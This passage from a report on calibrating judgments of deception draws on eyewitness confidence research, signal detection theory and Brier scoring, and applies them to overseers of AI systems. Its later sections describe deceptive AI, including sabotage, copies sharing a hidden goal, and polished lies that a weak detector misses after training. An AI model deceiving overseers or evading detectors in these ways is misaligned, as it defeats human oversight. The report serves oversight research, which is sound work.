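The fifth condition matters because a single remark can permanently distort a witness's account of how confident she was. *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay*, by Wells, Olson and Charman, describes the 1998 experiments in which Wells and Bradfield demonstrated this. Every witness saw a lineup without the culprit, so every pick was wrong. The experimenter told some witnesses "Good, you identified the suspect", told others that the suspect was someone else, and told the rest nothing. They all then reported how certain they had been when they made the pick. Those who were praised remembered being more certain than those who were told nothing.

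*The eyewitness post-identification feedback effect 15 years later* (Steblay, Wells and Douglass, 2014), a meta-analysis of the later research covering 7,000 participants, again found large effects. According to the National Academies slides, confirming feedback raised witnesses' recalled certainty and their willingness to testify by 0.98 standard deviations each. It also raised their ratings of how good their view had been (by 0.58) and how much attention they had paid (by 0.48). The feedback came after the crime, so it cannot have improved their actual view. An earlier meta-analysis, *Memory distortion in eyewitnesses* (Douglass and Steblay, 2006), found smaller effects on more objective estimates, such as how long the culprit had been in sight.

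Wells and Bradfield think that witnesses form no clear memory of how confident they were, so when someone asks, they work it out from what they now know. A witness who has just heard that she was right concludes that she must have been sure. Asking witnesses to spend three minutes thinking privately about their confidence before they received feedback largely removed the effect of the feedback, which supports this explanation. Wells and colleagues then tested 253 witnesses, all of them mistaken, and found that telling them they were right had just as much effect 48 hours after the lineup. Waiting 48 hours after the feedback to ask about their confidence made no difference either.

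Witnesses don't notice the influence of feedback either. In the 1998 experiments, those who denied that the feedback had affected their answers were affected as much as those who admitted it. Feedback also inflates the confidence of mistaken witnesses more than that of accurate ones, so it narrows the difference in confidence that helps distinguish them.

Feedback that inflates a witness's confidence can contribute to a wrongful conviction. Jennifer Thompson hesitated for nearly five minutes over a set of photographs before saying "I think this is the guy" about Ronald Cotton. The set contained only suspects, and the man who had raped her was not among them. Police then encouraged her, and by the trial in 1985 she was certain. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000 Thompson wrote that she had been completely confident when she first picked him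 out. She was sincere, but the feedback seems to have changed her memory of her own doubt.

### Disagreement about real cases

By 2016, DNA tests had overturned 349 American convictions, and mistaken identification had contributed to more than 70% of them. Wixted and Wells think that most of the mistaken witnesses, like Thompson, had low confidence at first, and that courts could have avoided many of the errors by paying attention to that initial confidence.

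Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) dispute this reading of the cases in *Convicting with confidence*. Garrett, a law professor, had examined the trial records in 161 of the convictions. In 34 cases (21%), witnesses testified that they had been uncertain at first. The total rises to 91 cases (57%) with the addition of witnesses who had first picked someone else or nobody, or who said they never saw the culprit's face. For the remaining 70 cases, the trial records don't show whether the witness had doubts. Police at the time rarely wrote down a witness's confidence, and they recorded the whole identification procedure in only four cases.

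Berkowitz and colleagues are right that these records cannot support the claim, which Wixted and others made in 2018, that no witness in the 161 cases was both mistaken and highly confident at the start. But the records also don't show that many witnesses were both. A witness who testified that she had always been sure may have misremembered, as Thompson did. And because exonerations include only cases that went wrong, they cannot show how often confident witnesses are right.

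A stronger objection is that other influences can distort a witness's confidence before the first lineup. Berkowitz and colleagues imagine a shop clerk in hospital after a customer punched him. He sees a newspaper photograph of a man arrested for a similar attack and decides that this man punched him. When police later show him a lineup, he picks the man with high confidence. Even if the lineup met all five conditions, his confidence would still come partly from the newspaper.

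Some witnesses are also worse judges of their own memory. Berkowitz and colleagues cite research in which people who were poor at recognizing faces were right only about 60% of the time when they said they were 100% confident. They add that confidence is less informative in young children and in witnesses aged 40 or older. *Child witness expressions of certainty are informative*, a study of 2,205 children, found a strong relation between confidence and accuracy from the age of ten and an emerging one from the age of seven. Accurate picks also tend to be faster, so speed can help identify reliable witnesses. Seale-Carlisle et al. regard both speed and confidence as strong indicators of accuracy, but only when police record them at the first lineup.

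Researchers also disagree about whether confidence is still informative when police have broken one of the five conditions. Palo Alto University's *Accuracy of eyewitnesses identifications of criminal suspects* quotes researchers who hold that confidence is informative only if police follow best practice. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017), in *Distilling the Confidence-Accuracy Message*, reply that this confuses "if" with "only if". Even in the unfair lineups that Wixted and Wells examined, confident witnesses were right more often than hesitant ones, though less often than they would have been in a fair lineup.

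Mickes and colleagues also argue that some of the conditions matter little for this purpose. In one experiment, 93% of the suspects whom witnesses picked were guilty, whether or not the experimenter had warned that the culprit might be absent. The warning mainly makes witnesses less willing to pick anyone. In another experiment, administrators who knew the suspect steered witnesses towards him. This made confidence more informative, because witnesses who followed the hints to an innocent suspect became less confident, while those who picked the guilty one did not. Garrioch and Brimacombe's experiment would lead one to expect the opposite, which suggests that the effect of a hint depends on how the administrator gives it.

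The two sides are partly answering different questions. Mickes and colleagues are concerned with discrimination, which an unfair lineup can leave largely intact. But an unfair lineup damages calibration, so witnesses who say they are "95% sure" will usually be right less than 95% of the time.

Elizabeth Loftus, whose research showed how misinformation alters memory, has been cautious. In *If I'm Certain, Is It True*, Loftus and Greenspan (2017) expected colleagues to be surprised that Wixted and Wells, who had argued in public, had worked together. They also credited the pair with "important new findings", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find*. Loftus later joined Berkowitz and Garrett in warning courts not to rely too heavily on confidence. Both sides agree that low confidence at the first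 lineup is a warning sign and that confidence in the courtroom is a poor guide to accuracy.

### Why witnesses do better than judges of lies

Wixted and Wells attribute the witnesses' success to the evidence available to them. A witness compares each face in the lineup with her memory and feels a stronger or weaker sense of recognition. In a fair lineup, usually only the culprit's face can produce strong recognition, because the memory is of his face. People have presumably learned from daily life that strong recognition tends to be right, so they report high confidence when they feel it and low confidence when they don't.

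Signal detection theory, which the previous section applied to lies, makes this more precise. Wixted and Wells give an example in which 37% of guilty faces and only 2% of innocent ones produce a signal strong enough for a high-confidence pick. If the witness is equally likely to see either kind of face, 37 of every 39 high-confidence picks are right, or 95%. At medium confidence the rates are 13% and 4%, so 76% of picks are right. At low confidence they are 13% and 9%, so 59% are right.

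This account also explains why poor viewing conditions reduce the accuracy of confident witnesses less than one might expect. Experimenters have shortened the view of the culprit from 90 seconds to 5, delayed the lineup by a week, and added a weapon to the scene. Such changes made witnesses less accurate overall, but those who were still highly confident were about as accurate as highly confident witnesses under better conditions. Fewer witnesses felt strong recognition, and the rest lowered their confidence. This pattern probably has limits. In a study that varied the distance to the person, high-confidence accuracy fell to about 70% at the longest distances, although that study did not use lineups.

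The Psychonomic Society's *Black-and-white* describes research in which confidence stated after the lineup decision was a better guide to accuracy than a prediction made beforehand. The reason is not yet known, but a witness who has not seen the lineup has no feeling of recognition to base a prediction on.

A person judging whether a statement is a lie has no memory of the truth to compare it with, only faint cues. Truths and lies differ in apparent honesty by just 0.24 standard deviations. In one lineup experiment, the innocent suspect was a digitally altered photograph of the culprit, and witnesses still told the two apart better than people tell lies from truths, with a separation of about 0.6 standard deviations. Even the witnesses' most confident picks of a suspect were right only about 70% of the time, so a person judging lies has even less reason to be confident.

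Deception adds a further difficulty because a liar tries to sound honest, whereas an innocent person in a lineup isn't trying to look like the culprit. An overseer who can only read two AI systems' explanations may face the same problem.

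## How much confidence weak evidence can support

Signal detection theory began with radar operators who had to decide whether a blip on a screen was an aircraft or noise. A judge of lies faces a similar decision. Each statement gives her an impression of how dishonest the speaker is. Lies seem slightly more dishonest than truths on average, but these impressions vary so much that the bell curves for lies and truths largely overlap. The judge sets a threshold and calls every statement that seems more dishonest than that a lie.

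Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. It limits how well anyone can use such impressions to tell lies from truths. The threshold only determines how suspicious the judge is. If she lowers it, she catches more lies but also accuses more honest speakers.

### From an impression to a probability

We can estimate d′ from the pooled human figures. People judge 47% of lies and 39% of truths to be lies. On a bell curve, 39% of cases fall more than 0.28 standard deviations above the centre, and 47% fall more than 0.08 standard deviations above it. The judge uses the same threshold for both, so the centre of the lies must be 0.28 − 0.08 = 0.20 standard deviations higher than the centre of the truths, and this distance is d′.

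The same two percentages give the likelihood ratio of a "lie" verdict, which is how many times more probable the verdict is if the speaker is lying than if not. The ratio is 0.47/0.39, or about 1.2. If lies and truths are equally common, the odds that a statement called a lie is one are therefore about 1.2 to 1. This is a probability of about 55%, the same as the figure found earlier by counting verdicts.

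A judge may know more than her verdict reveals, because some statements strike her as much more dishonest than others. When both curves have the same width, the likelihood ratio of an impression is e raised to the power d′ × k, where k is its distance in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two centres. With d′ at 0.20 and equal numbers of lies and truths, this gives:

| Distance from midpoint | Likelihood ratio | Warranted confidence | Statements at least this extreme |
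|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 1 in 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 60% | 1 in 21 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 65% | 1 in 350 |
| 7 | 4.1 | 80% | 1 in 300 billion |

Even an unusually strong impression, two standard deviations from the midpoint, supports only about 60% confidence.

These numbers are approximate because they come from pooled rates. The earlier figure of 0.24 is the average of the values that Bond and DePaulo calculated separately for 207 groups of judges, whose median was 0.22. Pooling lowers the estimate because it mixes groups with different thresholds, and thresholds are mostly what distinguishes one study from another. Groups that caught more lies also tended to misjudge more truths. With d′ at 0.24, an impression two standard deviations out supports 62% instead of 60%. (The 64% given earlier for the most extreme 5% of impressions is an average that includes even stronger ones.)

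A more serious objection is that the two curves may not have the same shape. In *Deception and Deception Detection*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine suggests that accuracy is slightly above chance because most people lie well but a few usually give themselves away. Suppose that 13% of lies were obvious and that judges could not tell the rest from truths at all. If they caught all the obvious lies and labeled 39% of the rest as lies, they would again identify 47% of all lies. But a judge who recognized one of the obvious lies could be nearly certain about it.

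This would be good news for overseers, but it implies that people's most confident "lie" verdicts are far more accurate than their hesitant ones. The evidence for that is mixed at best, since the reanalysis of 12 studies described earlier found no relation between confidence and accuracy. The 60% figure may be too low for the occasional blatant lie, but people do not seem good at recognizing such lies.

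A judge also cannot easily reach high confidence by adding up several cues. *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) lists the cues that researchers had studied at least ten times by 2003. The five strongest were missing detail, sounding uncertain, seeming nervous, a tense voice and a higher pitch. Each separated lies from truths by 0.21 to 0.30 standard deviations. If they were independent, a judge who combined them perfectly would be right about 62% of the time. But Levine points out that cues tend to occur together. A nervous speaker, for example, may well have a tense, high voice. If all five cues reflected the same nervousness, the judge would do no better than with the strongest cue alone, and would be right about 56% of the time.

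Estimates for individual cues have also shrunk as evidence accumulated. A 1981 meta-analysis put the effect of pitch at 2.26 standard deviations, and the 2003 analysis put it at 0.21. An overseer should therefore be wary of a likelihood ratio from a few early studies.

### Base rates

The calculation so far assumed that half of all statements are lies. For any other base rate, Bayes' rule gives the odds of a lie after seeing the evidence as the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. If one statement in ten is a lie, the odds start at 1 to 9. A human verdict of "lie" multiplies them by 1.2, which raises the probability of a lie from 10% to only 12%.

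A judge in that situation will be right most often if she believes everyone. To justify calling a statement a lie, she would need a likelihood ratio above 9, and with d′ at 0.20 that would take an impression about 11 standard deviations from the midpoint. This is a good argument for Levine's 2014 truth-default theory, which holds that people presume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious. Because most communication is honest, the presumption is usually right, although it leaves people open to the occasional lie.

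Maximizing the number of correct verdicts is often the wrong goal, because missing one sabotaged login page may do far more harm than investigating many honest answers. If an engineer reports a 12% probability of deception instead of only a verdict of "honest", whoever acts on the report can weigh the harm of missing sabotage against the effort of investigating.

The Park–Levine model, which Hee Sun Park and Levine published in 2001, describes how the base rate affects a judge's overall accuracy:

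accuracy = (accuracy on truths × share of truths) + (accuracy on lies × share of lies)

If people correctly judge 61% of truths and 47% of lies, their overall accuracy is 54% when half the statements are lies, about 60% when a tenth are, and about 48% when nine tenths are. Accuracy changes linearly with the share of lies as long as the judge's accuracy on truths and on lies stays the same. Levine, Clare and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. In all three, accuracy rose linearly with the share of honest messages, both for people who talked with the speaker and for those who only watched.

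Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how confident a judge should be in any particular verdict. When a tenth of statements are lies, the average judge is right 60% of the time, but her "true" verdicts are right 91% of the time and her "lie" verdicts only 12%. If she reported 60% confidence in every verdict, her average confidence would match her accuracy, but she would be far too hesitant about her "true" verdicts and far too confident about her "lie" verdicts.

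An experiment with AI judges shows how misleading overall accuracy can be. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, four language models judged 700 statements using prompts based on seven theories of deception. Depending on the theory, they called between 32% and 88% of the statements true, but their accuracy ranged only from 51% to 59%. The theories had mostly moved the models' threshold for calling a statement true. In one set of interviews about cheating, models prompted with truth-default theory made 376 judgments of truths and 72 of lies. They were right 73.7% of the time, less than the 84% they would have scored by calling every statement true, and they judged lies correctly only 12 times out of 72.

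Most of the older research avoids this problem by using equal numbers of truths and lies, as 343 of the 384 groups in Bond and DePaulo's meta-analysis did. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (Levine and Serota, 2025) re-examines that meta-analysis using truth-default theory, focusing on truth bias and the effects of this even split. The familiar 54% accuracy figure comes from studies with an even split, so an overseer should not apply it to a workplace where lies are rare.

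### A much better detector

Strong evidence is also sensitive to the base rate. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report a detector that caught 94% of lies in one test and raised false alarms on 3% of honest statements. An alarm from it has a likelihood ratio of about 31, compared with 1.2 for a person's "lie" verdict. The table gives the probability of a lie in each case:

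| Share of lies | After a person's "lie" verdict | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 97% | 6% |
| 10% | 12% | 78% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 24% | 0.06% |

The last row is easier to follow as a count. Among 10,000 statements, 100 are lies and 9,900 are honest. The detector catches 94 of the lies but also raises 297 false alarms, so only 94 of its 391 alarms point to actual lies. An overseer who was 94% confident in each alarm, because the detector catches 94% of lies, would be badly overconfident.

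The detector is still useful when lies are rare, because it reduces 10,000 statements to 391 that contain nearly all the lies, and an engineer could examine those 391 more closely. Running the same detector on them again would help much less than running an unrelated test, because whatever caused a false alarm the first time would probably cause another.

The calculation also assumes that the detector is as accurate in use as it was when tested. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested three detectors that did not read the models' written reasoning. The detectors typically averaged 81% to 85% accuracy across lies and honest statements on models instructed to lie, but fell to between 50% and 65% on models trained to lie. At 65%, assuming equal accuracy on both kinds of statement, the likelihood ratio of an alarm is 1.9. If half the statements are lies, an alarm then supports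 65% confidence instead of 97%.

The base rate is usually the least certain number. Nobody knows how often a new AI system deceives its users, and in this example raising the assumed rate from 1% to 10% raises the probability that an alarm is real from 24% to 78%. An overseer who cannot narrow the range of base rates should report the full range of results, or at least state which base rate she assumed.

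### Two systems that contradict each other

Disagreement between two systems is evidence. Suppose that systems A and B each have an independent 10% chance of deceiving the engineer about the login page. An honest system still has a 10% chance of being mistaken, and a deceptive system always states the falsehood.

Over 10,000 such questions, each system would give a false answer 1,900 times, 1,000 times through deception and 900 times by mistake. The two would contradict each other 3,078 times. In 1,620 of those cases one of them is deceiving, and in the other 1,458 an honest system has made a mistake. (They cannot both be deceiving, because then they would both give the same false answer.)

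A contradiction therefore means a 53% chance that one of the two is deceiving. The engineer does not know which, so the probability for each is about 26%, up from 10%. If testing then proves B wrong, the probability that B was deceiving rises to 53%. It rises no further because honest mistakes are nearly as common as deception in this example.

The result depends heavily on how often honest systems err. If they were wrong 30% of the time, the probability that the system proved wrong had been deceiving would be only 27%. If they were wrong 1% of the time, it would be 92%. An engineer therefore needs to know how hard the question was for an honest system before interpreting a wrong answer as a sign of deception.

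### Agreement between copies

If A and B agree, the probability that A is deceiving falls from 10% to 2.7%, because a deceptive A gives a false answer, which an independent B would contradict 81% of the time. This drop depends almost entirely on B being independent of A. Two copies of one model are not independent, since a hidden goal that makes one lie would probably make the other lie too.

One can represent this by supposing that the two systems sometimes share the same disposition, so that either both deceive or neither does. Their honest mistakes remain independent except in the last row:

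| Relation between the systems | If they agree: A is deceiving | If they agree: answer is false | If they disagree: A is deceiving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.7% | 5% | 26% |
| Same disposition half the time | 8% | 9% | 17% |
| Same disposition always | 12% | 13% | 0% |
| Same disposition and same mistakes | 10% | 19% | they never disagree |

If the copies are either all honest or all deceptive, their agreement makes deception slightly more likely, because honest copies sometimes disagree by accident and deceptive ones never do. If they also make the same mistakes, they always agree, so their agreement gives the engineer no evidence about whether they are deceptive, no matter how many copies are asked.

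Real copies probably fall somewhere between these rows, because randomness in text generation can lead two copies of a model to different answers. Systems from different developers are not fully independent, because they share the errors described at the start of this report. An overseer would have to estimate the degree of dependence from questions whose answers she knows, but a system that lies only on rare, important questions would look honest on all the others.

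### Choosing between two speakers

A contradiction also gives the engineer two explanations to compare, which is easier in principle than judging one. If she knows that exactly one of the two systems is lying and picks whichever seems more dishonest, she is right when the liar has the higher impression score. The liar's score is higher by 0.20 standard deviations on average (d′ = 0.20), but the difference between two scores varies more than either score alone, by a factor of √2. Her best possible accuracy is therefore the share of a bell curve below d′/√2, which is 56%, compared with the share below d′/2, which is 54%, when she judges a single speaker.

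Even this small advantage shrinks when the wrong answer may be an honest mistake. In the example above, 47% of contradictions involve no deception. A sincere but mistaken system presumably seems as honest as a sincere and correct one, so the engineer's impressions of honesty don't help her there. Across all contradictions, she would pick the right answer about 53% of the time.

Better evidence makes a large difference. If the engineer ran the detector from *Telling FIBS* on both independent systems and its error rates held, an alarm for B alone would make it 94% likely that B was deceiving. No alarm for either system would make it 94% likely that the disagreement was an honest mistake. Checking the code can be better still, since it may show which answer is right without anyone having to decide who is lying.

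### Speakers who choose their most convincing lies

The calculations so far treat lies as if the speaker picked them at random. A speaker that can predict the overseer's reaction might instead prepare several lies and use the most convincing one, which would change the shape of the curve for lies.

If half of all statements are lies and all speakers send the first version they write, a statement that seems very honest (two standard deviations from the midpoint on the honest side) has a 60% probability of being true. If liars instead write two versions of each lie and send the one that will seem more honest, while honest speakers still send their first version, the probability falls to 43%. If liars choose from ten versions, it falls to 15%.

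If a liar can choose from ten versions of a statement, one that seems very dishonest is almost certainly true, because the liar would not have sent it. An overseer who follows her impressions will therefore be wrong most often when they are strongest. When she is unsure and guesses at random, she will still be right half the time.

This example is extreme because it assumes that liars know exactly how the overseer will react to each version. People gain a smaller advantage when they can prepare. When Bond and DePaulo combined 15 experiments, they found that judges were slightly less accurate when speakers had time to plan, and that planned messages seemed slightly more honest. Comparisons between studies did not confirm the second result, so the effect on people may be small.

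Training AI systems on approval can select for convincing lies in the same way. In experiments from *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), one training method combined with a weak lie detector produced models that often lied in ways the detector missed.

The reversal depends on liars choosing from more versions of a statement than honest speakers do. If honest speakers also chose the most convincing of ten versions, the very honest-seeming statement would have about a 58% chance of being true, almost the same as without selection. A calibration test built from first-draft lies would therefore give an overseer the wrong probabilities for a system that polishes its lies more than its true answers.

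## How to measure an overseer's calibration

A calibration test needs many cases with known answers, and the overseer must state a probability for each before she learns the outcome. The tester can then group the judgments and compare confidence with accuracy, as in the engineer's ten judgments.

Rahman and colleagues started with COVID-19 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. They kept 121 whose false versions would also sound plausible, whose wording didn't hint at the answer, and whose truth didn't depend much on the date. Judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after the AI systems argued, so the researchers could see what the arguments had changed.

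Calibration is harder to measure for an engineer judging disputes at work, because the disputes whose answers she learns are not a random sample. A break-in may reveal that she approved an unsafe update, but nobody may ever find out that she blocked a safe one. A record of only the disputes that resolved themselves would therefore miss most of her needless refusals. It would be better to choose disputes at random, say one in twenty, and investigate them fully whatever she decided. She should also write down each probability immediately, because witnesses who were told they had picked the suspect remembered being surer than they had been.

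### What the number on the scale means

Judges may not treat a confidence rating as a probability. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges answered "true" or "false" and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the analysis classed ratings of 0 to 40 as low. A judge who thinks her answer has a 30% chance of being right should choose the other answer, which would then have a 70% chance. Judges who gave a rating of 30 therefore probably meant "not very sure". The study's Brier scores treat that 30 as a probability, so they partly reflect how judges interpreted the scale.

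The same rating can also mean different things to different people. If a judge takes 0 to mean a pure guess and 100 to mean certainty, her rating of 60 means an 80% chance of being right, while a colleague may use 60 to mean a 60% chance. The instructions should ask for the probability that the chosen answer is right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty, and explain that about eight in ten answers marked 80% should be right. Alternatively, the tester can ask for the probability that system A is right, from 0 to 100%, which gives both the verdict and the confidence in one number.

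AI overseers have trouble using the scale too. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six language models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 ("no confidence") to 100 ("absolute certainty"). Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most common ratings made up at least 78% of the total. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 about two thirds of the time, but only 79% of those answers were right. For every model, a 0–20 scale separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than a 0–100 scale. When the scale started at 60 instead of 0, the ratings still bunched near the top. Testers comparing AI overseers should therefore use the same scale for all of them and report it.

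### Two ways to score calibration

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group counted in proportion to its size:

expected calibration error = Σ (n / N) × |share right − average confidence|

Here n is the number of judgments in a group and N is the total. In the ten judgments at the start of this report, the engineer's gaps were 10 points at 60% confidence, 30 points at 80% and 15 points at 90%. The groups contained two, four and four judgments, so her calibration error is 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.20. It equals her average overconfidence only because every gap had the same sign. A judge who is too confident in some groups and too hesitant in others can have an average overconfidence of zero and still have a large calibration error.

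The Brier score splits into three parts. The earlier version of this split was for a judge who picks an answer and then says how sure she is. The more common version is for a judge who states the probability of an event, such as that a statement is a lie:

Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − b)² + b(1 − b)

In each group, p is the stated probability, q is the share of statements that proved to be lies, and w is the group's share of all judgments. The overall share of lies is b. The three terms are reliability, resolution and uncertainty, in that order. (Despite its name, reliability measures error, so lower is better.)

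*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* derives the judge's average squared error on a group of statements, where p is her stated probability that each is a lie and q is the fraction that are lies. The squared error is (1 − p)² for each lie and p² for each honest statement, so the average is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. The second remains even if she states the right one, because she cannot tell the statements within the group apart. Averaged over all statements, the second term equals uncertainty minus resolution.

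Suppose half of all statements are lies, and a judge gives each statement either an 80% or a 20% chance of being a lie but is right only 55% of the time. Lies make up 55% of the statements she marks 80% and 45% of those she marks 20%. A second judge sorts the statements identically but says 55% instead of 80% and 45% instead of 20%.

| | Says 80% or 20% | Says 55% or 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.0625 | 0 |
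| Resolution | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.31 | 0.2475 |

The uncertainty term is the Brier score of someone who always states the base rate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses it as a benchmark, so a forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term. The first judge fails this test because her reliability term is 25 times her resolution, although she has some ability to spot lies. Anyone who knows her record can correct her miscalibration by reading her 80% as 55%, but statistical correction cannot improve resolution, as Zhu and Ebert explain for weather forecasts.

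The version for picked answers gives the first judge the same total, 0.31, but a resolution of zero. She is always 80% sure of her verdict, so her confidence can't be used to tell which verdicts are right. A report should state which version it uses.

### How many judgments a test needs

Even a perfectly calibrated judge will usually show some calibration error by chance. Suppose she judges how likely each of 100 statements is to be a lie, and her judgments fall into ten groups of ten, centred on 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. In the 65% group, 6.5 of the ten statements should be lies on average, but the actual number will often be five or eight. Expected calibration error averages the sizes of these gaps and ignores their direction, so hers will be about 0.10 on average. With 1,000 judgments it would be about 0.03, and with 10,000 about 0.01.

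*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proposes estimating how much of the error is due to luck and subtracting it. For each group, the method simulates repeating the test many times, with results varying by chance around the observed share, and subtracts the amount by which the average simulated gap exceeds the observed one. Suppose a judge says 80% ten times. If she is right eight times, her observed gap is zero and the simulated gaps average 10 points, so the method subtracts 10. If she is right six times, her observed gap is 20 points and the simulated gaps average about 21.4, so it subtracts only about 1.4. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) gives a faster way to calculate the same correction.

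The correction is only a rule of thumb. It does nothing for a group in which every judgment was right, because the observed results then don't vary. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) compared several estimators and found that the best choice depends on how well calibrated the tester expects the model to be, but that is what the tester is trying to measure. *V-ECE* (2026) instead splits the data, using one part to learn how to correct the judge's numbers and the other to measure how much the correction helps. If the learned correction is poor, this method understates the error, whereas the usual one overstates it.

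Luck also distorts the parts of the Brier score. Chance differences between groups count as resolution, which makes a judge seem more skilled than she is. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the usual calculation therefore overestimates how well a forecaster would score after correction.

Estimating average overconfidence takes far fewer judgments than estimating a full calibration curve. For a judge who is right about 60% of the time, 100 judgments give a 95% margin of error of about 10 points either way. A margin of 5 points takes about 370 judgments, and 3 points about 1,000. The engineer's overconfidence of 20 points was estimated from only ten judgments, which give a margin of about 30 points. Small differences in skill also take many judgments to detect. If a judge is right 55% of the time, a test needs about 780 judgments to have an 80% chance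 of showing that she does better than guessing.

Confirming that an error is rare takes a large sample, even if the error never occurs in it. If an overseer raises no false alarms in 300 honest cases, her true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1%, because at that rate she would have a 5% chance of raising none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 honest cases without a false alarm.

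The tester must also count the same kind of unit that the overseer will judge. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake of this sort in published code for a lie detector that uses a model's internal activations. The designers meant to allow false alarms on 1% of honest responses, but their code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole responses. Correcting this reduced the share of lies the detector caught in one test from 96% to 73.2%.

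All these sample sizes assume independent judgments. Rahman and colleagues collected 448 debate sessions from only 51 people, an average of about nine each. One person's judgments tend to resemble each other, so a standard correction is to divide the number of judgments by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of judgments per person and r is the correlation between one person's judgments. If r were 0.1, the 448 sessions would provide about as much information as 250 independent ones.

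The loss is much greater when a few AI models supply all the cases. With the same correlation, 1,000 statements from ten models give about as much information as 92 independent ones, and adding more statements from those ten models could never raise that figure above 100. A tester can get realistic margins of error by repeatedly resampling whole judges or whole models instead of single judgments. Adding models helps more than adding statements, as long as the models are not closely related.

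### Whether confidence sorts right from wrong

A perfectly calibrated judge may still be guessing, so a test must also measure whether right judgments tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen right judgment has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The engineer's six right and four wrong judgments form 24 pairs of one right and one wrong judgment. The right judgment has the higher confidence in 11 pairs and ties in eight, so her AUROC is 15/24, or about 0.63.

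AUROC does not measure calibration. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the example of someone who reports 100% confidence whenever she is right and 99% whenever she is wrong. Her AUROC is 1, even though every answer she gives with 99% confidence is wrong.

AUROC also depends on how hard the task is. In the signal detection model from the previous section, a judge of lies with a d′ of 0.20 and perfect insight into her own impressions would have an AUROC of only about 0.53. A judge with equally perfect insight but a d′ of 2, who is right 84% of the time, would reach about 0.80. This difference comes from the difficulty of the task, since both judges have the same insight.

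Meta-d′ separates insight from skill at the task. It is the d′ that a judge with perfect insight would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If a judge's actual d′ is 2 but her ratings are only as informative as those of a perfectly insightful judge with a d′ of 1, her meta-d′ is 1. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives the M-ratio, here 0.5, which shows how much of the available information her confidence ratings reflect. Servajean and Servajean tested three language models on three tasks, with at least 10,000 trials for each, and every M-ratio was below 1.

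*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 such measures on large sets of human data. AUROC and meta-d′ rose sharply as tasks became easier. The M-ratio largely removed this effect but slightly overcorrected. Two halves of one person's data gave similar results only when the test had at least 100 trials. Results from different days agreed poorly. Even with 400 trials, the M-ratio's agreement across days was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect. An M-ratio can therefore describe a group of overseers, but it is a poor basis for choosing the most self-aware one.

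The M-ratio is close to useless for judges of lies because it divides by d′, which is typically only 0.20 for them. With 100 truths and 100 lies, the standard error of d′ is about 0.18, almost as large as d′ itself.

Selective accuracy, the share of judgments meeting a confidence threshold that are right, is easier to interpret. The tester reports it with coverage, the share of all judgments that meet the threshold. The engineer is right 60% of the time overall. Her judgments at 80% confidence or more are 62.5% accurate and cover 80% of cases, while those at 90% are 75% accurate and cover 40%. A company could act on her most confident judgments and send the rest for a slower investigation.

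A judge who is usually right will have high selective accuracy at any confidence threshold, even if its confidence is a poor guide to which of its judgments are correct. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) found that when language models answered only the half of the questions they were most confident about, their accuracy on that half depended mainly on their overall accuracy, while their improvement over answering every question depended on how informative their confidence was. A report should therefore give both the selective accuracy and the improvement.

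### Honest cases, deceptive cases and new base rates

A low overall calibration error can hide serious faults. The judge in the previous section who reports 60% confidence in every verdict has an expected calibration error of almost zero when a tenth of all statements are lies. If the tester groups her judgments by verdict as well as by confidence, her error rises to 0.38, because her "true" verdicts are right far more often than her "lie" verdicts.

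The tester should also report separately how the overseer treats honest and deceptive statements, so that anyone can recalculate her calibration for a different base rate of lies. Even a perfectly calibrated overseer will look miscalibrated on each kind alone. If she calls 100 statements "true" with 80% confidence, 80 are honest and 20 are lies. She is right about all the honest ones, which makes her look underconfident, and wrong about all the lies, which makes her look wildly overconfident.

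Suppose an overseer says "80% likely to be a lie" about 80 of 100 lies and 20 of 100 honest statements, and says "20% likely" about the rest. When half of all statements are lies, she is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose she judges 100 lies and 900 honest statements. She will say "80% likely" about 80 lies and 180 honest statements, so only 31% of those statements will be lies. Her 80% is now 49 points too high, even though she can tell lies from honest statements as well as before.

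Cooney and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest statements. Because this figure doesn't depend on the share of statements that are lies, it is suitable for comparing detectors, but an overseer can't use it to judge how much to believe a particular alarm.

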